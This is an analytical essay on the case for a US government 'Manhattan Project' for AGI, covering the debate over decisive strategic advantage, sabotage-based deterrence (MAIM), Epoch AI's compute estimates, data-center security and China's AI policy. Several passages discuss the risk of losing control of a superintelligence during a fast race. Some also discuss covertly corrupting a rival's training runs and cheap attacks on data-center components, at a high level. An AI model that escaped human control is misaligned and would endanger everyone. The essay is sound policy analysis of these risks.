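OpenAI also had an interest in how AGI was defined. Under its contract with Microsoft, a declaration by OpenAI's board that it had built AGI would end Microsoft's rights to the technology that followed, so a looser definition could have been worth a great deal to OpenAI. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. This made a loose definition less useful under the contract, but it did not restrict how Altman defined AGI in interviews.

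The companies' best reply is that they are risking their own money. Altman made a version of this argument in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. He wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that it should be allowed to fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix. He said the company was spending so early because it liked what it saw coming in its research and because large projects take a long time to build.

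A chief executive who expects to need a data center in three years does have to order it now, and spending that much is better evidence than an interview that he believes his own claims about AGI. But the spending shows only that he expects the data center to pay for itself. AGI would help, but ordinary sales might be enough. Much of the money also belongs to lenders and shareholders, who share the losses if the investment fails, whereas a chief executive who waits gives up his chance to lead the industry. He can therefore have good reason to build for an early date even if he privately thinks a later one is more likely.

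Altman has sometimes spoken against his own interest. In August 2025, he told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, while also predicting that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers. Such remarks make his forecasts harder to dismiss as a sales pitch, but the forecasts still lack evidence. He and Son can see unpublished research and may know something important. But unlike Aschenbrenner, neither supported his date with a calculation that a skeptic could check.

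## The dispute over whether the first to build AGI gains a decisive advantage, 2025

A race to build AGI makes sense only if coming second is much worse than coming first, and in 2025 researchers disagreed about whether it would be. Most countries do well with technology invented elsewhere, so even if Altman and Son were right that AGI would arrive by January 2029, the United States would not necessarily have to build it first.

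The central term in the dispute, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a lead in technology and other resources big enough for "complete world domination", a phrase Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote. He thought a single project was more likely to get such a lead if AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks. If the change took decades, other projects would have time to catch up.

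A decisive advantage is a much higher standard than being the strongest. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and in that time the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe and built its own bomb. People who expect AI to give a decisive advantage can reply that the early bombs were few, and that superintelligence would be useful for far more than destroying cities. But having a revolutionary weapon first did not let the United States dominate everyone, and arguments for an AGI program often treat the two as the same.

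If a "decisive advantage" means domination, the first country to build AGI wins the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because no level of GDP counts as winning. If AGI brings large benefits but not domination, a country that builds it second can still catch up.

### A coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to use such a lead. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. He thought that AI smarter than a Nobel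 Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026", though it might take much longer.

The plan depends on AGI arriving early more than it seems to, because part of the coalition's lead would come from withholding chips, and a rival with 15 years to respond could build its own chip industry. The plan also doesn't need a national project. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, so the United States alone could not withhold either.

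The phrase "eternal 1991" also shows the difficulty with the plan, because the year Americans see as their victory in the Cold War was, for Russia, the year the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Katzke and Futerman argue that by talking this way, advocates of a race give the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to fear for their security.

### From a small lead to a large one

Some of the best arguments for the premise come from people who oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes much the same acceleration as Aschenbrenner, with thousands of copies of an AI researcher making a decade of progress in a year. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

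An example with invented numbers shows what this would do to a small lead. Suppose the follower is three months behind, and each country's research becomes ten times as fast once it is automated. Suppose also that both have to stop after 60 months' worth of progress, because going further would take better chips than anyone can make. The table measures progress in months at the ordinary speed, starting from the point at which a country can automate research.

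| Months since the leader automated research | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The follower still reaches every stage three months after the leader, but for a while three months bring as much progress as two and a half years ordinarily would. The gap in progress stays above half its peak for about six months, and the leader has to use it in that time or find a way to keep the follower from catching up.

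The leader could try to use its advantage through cyberattacks, ordinary military force or economic growth. Cyberattacks would be quickest because software doesn't need a factory. Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND asked in testimony to a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could match a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). He described a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the enemy unable to strike back through its own computers. The enemy might still have nuclear missiles on submarines.

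Military force takes longer because it requires building weapons, and economic growth takes longer still. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racers' reasoning, AGI automates most labor, the winner's economy and technology advance far beyond its rivals', and military superiority follows. That sequence seems plausible over ten years but not over six months.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the first to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage only if AI improves military capability in a sudden leap and the result can defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the improvement is gradual, other countries can run their own projects and stay roughly level. They can also see when they are losing, and can spy on the leader or attack it long before its advantage becomes decisive.

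This argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, though an early date makes it urgent. A three-month lead could become decisive in 2027 or in 2050, provided that AI research speeds up sharply at that point.

### If the racers are right

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' premises that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that on these premises a race is more dangerous than restraint.

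The first danger is war, because if an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have to act before the system was built. It might attack data centers or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep the project secret, but that would be hard because the project would need enormous data centers and power supplies. Or China might expect to win, but it would expect that only if the race was very close, and then neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

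If Chinese spies can steal the American models, the United States loses its lead, but security good enough to stop them gives China more reason to attack.

As evidence, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players don't face the real consequences of war. Some historical evidence points the other way. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb program before 1949, when the Soviets could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and in the 1960s it considered striking China's program and decided against it. But US leaders may have thought they could live with a nuclear-armed rival, and a rival with superintelligence is supposed to be more dangerous.

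The second danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves researchers little time to work out how to control each new system. It also requires a system that can defeat the armed forces of a great power, so its owners probably couldn't stop it if they lost control of it.

The third danger is that the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the police that the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

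The racers' best answer is that these dangers don't go away if the United States stops. An example in the paper supports this. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as an uncontrolled one, the United States takes the smaller risk by building its own. Restraint is better only if something can reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

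Katzke and Futerman think that an agreement with inspections could do this. They compare the situation to a trust dilemma, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In their example, each country scores 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that the other will too, so even poor inspections might be enough.

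The 11 percent threshold depends on the high score given to mutual restraint. If restraint by both countries scored 3 instead of 10, each would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. A government that expects superintelligence to cure diseases and bring wealth may well give restraint the lower score.

The paper takes no position on when superintelligence will arrive, but it could arrive too soon or too late for an agreement to work. The first US–Soviet agreement to limit strategic weapons took two and a half years to negotiate, so one on superintelligence might come too late if the technology is two years away. If it is 20 years away, inspections may be harder, because they rely on the project needing huge, conspicuous data centers. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could remove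 that need.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to interfere, and they want to base a strategy on this, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting its training, then escalate to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. The strategy is meant to keep any country from trying, since each knows the others would respond this way.

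*Superintelligence Strategy* objects to a Manhattan Project for AI mainly because the project's supporters assume that China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence, without trying to prevent it. A stronger case that the winner will dominate everyone makes this assumption less believable, because it gives China more reason to intervene.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterrence but doubt that it would last. Bombing a data center doesn't stop algorithms and chips from improving, and a country could eventually train a superintelligence without a giant data center. Deterrence would therefore only delay superintelligence.

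They also worry about how the threat would be carried out. A well-funded project could use its own AI systems to find and fix weaknesses until cyberattacks and secret sabotage no longer worked, leaving only missiles. A government might then fire missiles at a data center because it mistakenly believed a dangerous training run was under way inside.

The arrangement can also work only if both sides understand it. A country that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy won't expect anybody to go to war over it, and may cross the line without noticing. Critics besides Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have also questioned MAIM, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their April 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

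In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, so governments will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful question is how to make those threats stable. This is a good answer to people who say only that sabotage is dangerous, but a weaker one to people who say it would fail, because a government that thinks it can withstand the attack has no reason to stop.

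RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports the prediction that governments would turn to sabotage. Its simple model treats the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding "wonder weapons" or the chance to strike first makes the outcome worse. But the result depends on the payoffs the modeler chose, and Katzke and Futerman get the opposite result from different payoffs.

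In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend almost the reverse of MAIM. They think that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States. They would make the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and recover, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces harder to destroy, so that an enemy would gain less from striking first.

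Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires data centers to stay vulnerable, while the alternative strategy requires them to be resilient. Which is safer depends on the disputed premise that the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone. If the premise is true, a country that can't stop its rival's project is in terrible danger, and resilience on both sides increases that danger. If it is false, that country has lost little, and a war over data centers would be a pointless disaster.

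### Inventing AGI and putting it to use

Mitre treats a decisive weapon as one possibility among several. His testimony drew on a RAND paper he had written with Joel Predd a month earlier. Besides wonder weapons, they list a gradual shift in the sources of national power, help for amateurs who want to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act independently of people, and instability caused by the competition itself.

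Only the first of these clearly rewards the country that builds AGI first. An amateur who obtains a virus with an AI's help is just as dangerous if the AI is American. On the shift in national power, Mitre says that military innovation has historically favored countries that adopt a technology well over those that achieve the breakthrough. AI might, for example, favor forces that hide over forces that search for them, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. The armed forces that adjusted best to such changes would gain, even if another country had invented the AI.

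Mitre calls the pace of progress uncertain and hotly debated, but thinks that AGI is plausible enough, and its consequences serious enough, for the government to plan for it. This is a much better argument for planning than for a race. A supporter of a race could reasonably answer that one of the five problems deserves more than a fifth of the attention if it might mean losing everything. But that answer needs an estimate of how likely a decisive weapon is, and Mitre told the senators only that AGI "might" produce one.

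The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that new abilities change the world only as fast as people and institutions learn to use them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AGI spreads in a similar way, a country that invents it a few months early gains very little, since its rival will have the same technology long before either has finished adopting it.

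If one army gets AGI three months before another but takes eight years to reorganize around it, and the second army takes only five, the second finishes almost three years ahead. Speed of adoption matters more than the order of invention in this example, because the three years saved in reorganizing are 12 times the first army's three-month lead.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose 2023 study of earlier general-purpose technologies Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, doubt that countries can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On their view, strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the weapons that matter, such as drones. Alex Weisiger, in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), expects the country that develops AGI to gain some military advantage, but thinks people can easily overstate it and that coming first matters less than they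 expect. Weisiger makes no claim about whether AGI is near.

There are two good replies to the argument from slow adoption. First, AGI, unlike an electric motor, could do much of the adopting itself. A company has to retrain its staff to use new machines, but an automated worker could arrive already trained, and the company could copy it as often as it liked. Second, the most worrying uses need very few adopters. AI companies will readily use AI in their own research, and a single intelligence agency could carry out a cyberattack. So slow adoption is a strong objection to the idea that AGI would quickly make a country's economy or army dominant, but a weak one to the idea that it would quickly produce better AI and better cyberweapons.

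### What a racer has to assume

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing in July 2025, dispute the claim of a decisive advantage more directly. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. AI may never reach a level at which it can dominate any rival even one level behind, though supporters of racing seem to imagine that it will. An AI at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but be unable to defeat one at level 29. In that case, the winner would need a large lead, which it might fail to get for several reasons.

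Followers can learn from the leader by training their own models on the answers its models give, or they can steal the models. People generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a determined and well-funded state. Each advance at the frontier may also cost more than the last, while catching up stays cheap.

A natural objection is that automated research could take the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone catches up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress also makes humans more likely to lose control, in which case no country has the advantage. Their answer fails if the leader can keep control of its systems throughout a very fast acceleration.

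They also argue that racing would damage safety research whenever AGI arrives. If a race doubles the pace of AI progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Even if AI did what its developers intend, a government or a small group could use it to seize power.

They show how these arguments change the decision by giving points to each outcome and revising them step by step.

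| Stage of the argument | Neither races | You race alone | Your rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is riskier than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A decisive advantage is doubtful | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Deterrence limits the risks and cooperation brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They ask readers not to take the numbers too seriously beyond their order. In the first two rows, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They say the third row changes this, but the only change is that racing now ties with holding back if the rival holds back. Racing is still better if the rival races, so a country loses nothing by it. Holding back becomes the better choice only in the last row, and only if the rival is likely enough to do the same. The case for racing in their table therefore fails because of the benefits of cooperation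 rather than doubts about the decisive advantage.

Their case may be stronger than the table suggests. They lower the value of racing alone because the winner might not dominate, but they don't raise the value of losing. Yet they acknowledge elsewhere that losing would be much less frightening without domination. If coming second were worth 2 instead of 0, holding back would be better than racing, even against a rival that raced. An advocate of racing would then have to show that losing was still disastrous, which again depends on whether a decisive advantage exists.

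The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that AGI may be feasible soon. But most of its reasons for doubting a decisive advantage concern theft, imitation and the size of each advance, and would be just as strong if AGI arrived in 2045.

### Late is different from gradual

People who expect AGI soon often also expect it to arrive suddenly, because automated research would make it both. But AGI could arrive late and suddenly, or soon and in small steps. These possibilities have different effects on the arguments about whether the first builder gains a decisive advantage.

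| Argument | AGI comes late, with a sudden jump | AGI comes gradually, soon or late |
|---|---|---|
| A small lead becomes decisive | Holds, though a different country may lead by then | Fails, because rivals keep pace |
| A coalition of democracies can stay ahead by withholding chips | Weaker, because rivals may make their own | Weaker, because a lead is worth less |
| Racing could provoke a war | Holds | Mostly fails, unless rivals wrongly expect a jump |
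| The people who control the AI could seize power | Holds | Weaker, because others have similar AI |
| Sabotage can deter a bid for dominance | Weaker, if AGI no longer needs giant data centers | Has little to deter |
| Adopting AGI well matters more than inventing it | Weaker, because the AI could do much of the adopting | Holds, and is at its strongest |
| Racing leaves less time for safety research | Holds | Holds |

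The prospect of gradual progress is the strongest objection to the case for a race, but it also undermines much of Katzke and Futerman's case against one, because they also assume a sudden jump. A government that expected gradual progress could compete with China in AI as it does in aircraft or medicine, without expecting any one model to decide the outcome.

A late date for AGI changes less on its own. It removes the urgency and leaves more time to negotiate, improve security or prepare the armed forces, but a sudden jump in AI capabilities in 2045 would still frighten whoever was behind.

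The risk of war depends less on what AI will do than on what governments believe it will do, because they act on those beliefs. Mitre warned that beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and whether the first to build it gains an advantage, could matter as much as the technology. Perry World House's collection of expert papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), considers whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself. Before AGI, nobody can check whether a jump in AI capability is coming, and governments have to guess what their rivals expect. A Manhattan Project for AGI would strongly suggest that the United States expected such a jump, even if Congress had funded it without any forecast.

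## How much sooner a government program could reach AGI

Even if reaching AGI first would be decisive, that justifies a government program only if the program brings AGI forward. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, July 2025) estimates that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. Berg and Ho assumed the project would have plenty of money and political support, and looked for the physical limits. They weren't recommending or predicting such a project.

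### The calculation

Berg and Ho start from two historical budgets. The Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4 percent of GDP would be about $122 billion in today's economy. NASA took about 0.8 percent at the peak of the Apollo program, or $244 billion. They use the larger figure and assume three years of spending at that rate:

$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

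The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up the three years, with each year's chips doing 1.3 times as much per dollar as the previous year's. Nvidia's H100 chip performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar it costs, and a 100-day training run lasts 8.64 million seconds. Chips reach about 40 percent of their theoretical speed in training, but they run twice as fast with less precise numbers.

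The arithmetic in Berg and Ho's first estimate is correct. They also make a second estimate, using projected Nvidia sales to arrive at the equivalent of 27 million H100s in the United States, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the same 40 percent and doubling, the result should be about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is closer to their headline figure. A run of that size would use about 9,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's training run.

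The "two years" depends on how quickly companies would have scaled up training anyway. When Berg and Ho wrote, the largest training run was for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, which used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run grows fourfold a year from there, companies would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in August 2029, 19 months after the program would. The program's lead is longer if companies instead follow Epoch AI's earlier study, in which data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

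The next table changes only the yearly spending in the formula.

| Yearly spending, for three years | Training run by end of 2027 (FLOP) | When the trend gets there | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $61 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁸ | March 2028 | 3 |
| $122 billion | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | September 2028 | 9 |
| $244 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | March 2029 | 15 |
| $488 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁹ | September 2029 | 21 |

Each doubling of the budget gains six months, because the trend itself doubles every six months. Each further six months therefore costs twice as much as the last, and small errors in the budget hardly change the gain. Like Levin and Maas, Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives 0.4 percent for Apollo alone. Its figures imply about 0.6 percent for the whole of NASA, not 0.8, but using 0.6 would reduce the gain by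 only two or three months.

### Next to $725 billion

Berg and Ho noted that $244 billion a year was roughly what American companies would spend on AI hardware anyway if Nvidia's sales kept growing. The largest companies' investment plans have since far exceeded that figure. By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion that year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

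| Spending in one year | Share of GDP | In an economy of $30.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo, at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA during Apollo, at 0.8% | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| The four companies' plans for 2026 | 2.4% | about $725 billion |

The companies' total includes warehouses, ordinary cloud servers and buildings abroad. But even if only a third went to AI in the United States, that amount would match NASA's budget in the table.

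If Congress added $122 billion a year to the $725 billion, every company might be able to buy 17 percent more computing power. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, each new size of run would then come about six weeks sooner. Adding $244 billion would bring it forward by about eleven weeks. If Congress gave the whole $122 billion to one company with a budget like Amazon's $220 billion, that company would gain a little less than four months. The gains would be smaller if the extra money pushed up the price of chips, one of the difficulties that Berg and Ho say they left out.

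Public money would matter more if private money ran short, and in autumn 2026 there were signs that it might. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Four tech giants lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) concluded that even four highly profitable companies could no longer pay for so much construction from their own cash.

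Even so, the four have hardly cut their plans for 2026 since July. Alphabet intends to raise $85 billion from investors and Meta $95 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America forecast that the largest data center companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. If investors refused, as some lenders to Stargate's builders have, a government could keep the work on its existing schedule, but that is a different argument from the one for a race.

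### Power, permits and chips

Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. A company in that position needs electricity, equipment or a permit more than a grant, and a government has powers over these that no company has.

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power plants larger than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho think a program could avoid that wait by claiming most of the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas generation that companies planned to install in 2027, using the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first. The generators would cost about $8 billion, much less than the chips. The government could also take electricity from nearby plants. Expanding the Abilene site to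 7.4 gigawatts would use 2 or 3 percent of Texas's generating capacity.

Berg and Ho's figure for power looks too low. They appear to assume that chips running at 40 percent of their top speed draw 40 percent of their full power, but a chip that is waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity. At 80 percent of full power, the cluster would need nearly 15 gigawatts, well above the total new gas generation they were counting on. A program could spread the chips over several sites, an option they leave aside because they wanted to test the hardest case. Even so, power could delay the project more than they suggest.

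Permits are the easiest of the three for a government to fix, since governments issue them. A government can do this without a national AGI project, though it may still be slow. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made 103 recommendations. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on most of them, but work on infrastructure and energy was still unfinished.

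Chips are the hardest input for the government to increase. It can't order a Taiwanese factory to make more of them, but it can decide who in the United States uses the ones that arrive. Berg and Ho think this power alone would save about a year. Putting all the country's AI computing under one organization would give it four or five times as much as the largest single project has, and on the usual trend a fourfold increase takes twelve months.

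Companies may do some of this pooling themselves. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, projected that the leading company's share of the world's AI computing would grow by half each year until the end of 2027. If the largest project's share of American computing first rose from a fifth to two-fifths, a merger would save it eight months instead of fourteen.

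Pooling most of the country's AI chips for a training run would also interrupt services that businesses and the public use every day, and it would cut off the revenue that pays for the next chips. The government was the only customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so neither program had to take a product away from existing users.

### Securing what the government takes over

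The year gained by pooling comes from using data centers that already exist. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI doubt that these are secure enough. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, they interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the facility, which was worth about $2 billion. The facility's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year.

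Other weaknesses don't have such a cheap fix. Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts, which could hide a means of sabotage. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips used to manage a server even when it is switched off. The Harrises want the United States to make its own controllers and as many other critical components as possible, which they expect to take years.

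Staffing is another problem. The Harrises say that a large fraction of the researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom the Chinese government could pressure. Security clearances generally go only to US citizens, so a secret project would have to do without many of these researchers or make exceptions for them, and wait for background checks on everyone else.

The Harrises call for a new data center with security designed in from the start. In April 2025, they reported that many people in Silicon Valley expected AI to be able to automate most software engineering within a year. They argued that if those people were right, the government might need to start building within months. But officials who don't yet expect superintelligence have little reason to pay for such a data center, and by the time they do, there may not be enough time left to build one.

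This is hard to combine with the Epoch estimate. A project that waits for secure buildings and American components loses the year it would have gained by pooling. If a project goes ahead in the existing buildings, China may get the results too, and the Harrises think the United States has no lead to lose until the laboratories are secure. They accept that perfect security is impossible and that any project would have to trade some security for speed. Readers can't judge that trade very well from their evidence, because much of it is anonymous or redacted, and people whose job is planning attacks tend to find vulnerabilities. But the long waits for replacement equipment don't depend on secret testimony, and they alone would make it risky to put the whole effort at a single large site.

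### Merging the competitors

Forethought's researchers were unsure whether pooled computing would outweigh the drawbacks of bureaucracy and lost competition. Aschenbrenner's way of counting progress gives a rough idea of how the answer could depend on how long the project runs. A merger that quadruples computing power gains 0.6 orders of magnitude at once. Better algorithms normally add about 0.5 a year. If the merged project improved its algorithms only half as fast, it would lose 0.25 a year and use up the gain in about two and a half years. If it improved them a fifth more slowly than normal, the gain would last six years.

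On these numbers, a merger makes more sense the closer AGI is. It also has to happen quickly, because a year spent on reorganization could use up the whole benefit. That would be difficult, since rival companies have different software, different chips and staff who chose not to work for their competitors.

A single project might also provoke China sooner. Forethought suggests that China could try harder to steal the models or blockade Taiwan, which would stop the supply of chips. On the other hand, if the project did increase the American lead, the United States would have time to slow down later and make its systems safe. Forethought's researchers doubt that it would slow down, because a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

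Their best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have reasons to expose each other's misconduct and to sell their best systems widely, whereas a monopoly can promise to do these things and then break that promise. They say they could easily be wrong. They also describe a compromise in which a central project would do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, and several companies would then refine and sell the models. This would keep much of the benefit of pooling resources and leave some competition in the later stages, which have produced a lot of recent progress.

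### More computing and earlier AGI

A program that put computing two years ahead might bring AGI forward by less than two years, because progress also depends on algorithms. If computing grows fourfold a year, two years of growth is 1.2 orders of magnitude. Computing and algorithms together normally add about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, so on Aschenbrenner's accounting the program would bring AGI forward by about 13 months. The year gained by pooling alone would bring it forward by six or seven months. The twelve-month saving in the earlier example of the useful window was an invented number, and achieving it would require nearly everything in the Epoch estimate to go right.

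Some of the work also has to happen in order. Developers run many smaller experiments before a large training run to find out what will break. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A program that tried to scale up training runs 500-fold in two and a half years would have to fit several rounds of such experiments into that time.

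A more basic objection is that no amount of computing power will produce AGI without new ideas. In March 2025, AAAI, the main scientific society for AI research, published a survey in which 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up" current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI (AAAI 2025; Landymore, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held the same view about language models, according to Fortune (2025).

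The survey had 475 participants, but they chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. So the 76 percent may describe a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI. The question also didn't mention dates, so someone could think scaling would fail and still expect AGI by 2030 if they thought the missing ideas would come soon.

The AAAI panel already knew about models that use extra computing to reason before they answer, but The Decoder reported that the panel still saw fundamental weaknesses in long-term planning, memory and continuous learning. General AI capabilities have since improved faster than before, so it was wrong to read the survey as a sign that progress was about to stall. Tillman (2026), in Forethought's newsletter, thinks that reasoning before answering is probably the cause of the faster improvement.

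This gives some support to both sides. The new models turned more computing into better results, as believers in scaling had expected, but through a training method that researchers first had to find. If the government had merged the laboratories in 2023 and spent everything on larger versions of GPT-4, it would have had far more computing than any company. To find the new training method, it would also have needed someone to argue for trying something else and a director willing to divert chips to it.

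## Whether China is trying to build AGI first, 2017 to 2026

A faster American program is most valuable if another country is also trying to build AGI. Jacob Helberg said in 2024 that China was trying to, and Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report contained no evidence of it. Researchers have since gathered much evidence from government plans, laboratory websites and executives' speeches. The source of each statement matters, because a company founder may want AGI while the officials above him mostly want more productive factories.

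Much also depends on how one translates 通用人工智能, which can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Luong's reading of it as broadly capable AI comes from *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022). William Hannas, a former CIA expert on open Chinese sources who now works at CSET, has since argued that China is in a race to AGI, so people who agree on what the term means can still disagree about whether China is racing.

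### The central government and the military

In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a three-step plan for AI (available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). None of the steps had AGI as its goal.

| Document | Goals with dates | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | 2020: keep pace with the most advanced countries. 2025: lead the world in some technologies. 2030: be the world's primary center of AI innovation | Not among the goals |
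| "AI Plus" policy, August 2025 | 2027: more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices. 2030: more than 90 percent. 2035: an "intelligent economy" | No goal |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Covers 2026 to 2030 | "Explore" ways to develop general AI, with no date |

The sums of money in the 2017 plan are targets for the size of industries, not research budgets. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) by 2030.

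The State Council's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 covered AI in general, from speech recognition to driverless cars. Reading it as a goal of building AGI by 2030 requires a forecast that the best AI in 2030 will be AGI, which the State Council did not make in its goals. Some of its wording was consistent with a race: it wanted a "first-mover advantage" in AI and hoped to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology. It also admitted that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in theory.

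The AI Plus policy is even more clearly about using AI. In the policy, which CSET translated as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the State Council tells officials to apply AI to crop breeding, elder care and bidding for public contracts. It also asks for better basic theory, new model designs, very large computing clusters and "multi-path technology exploration". A government would want these things whether it was pursuing AGI or practical applications such as better farm machinery.

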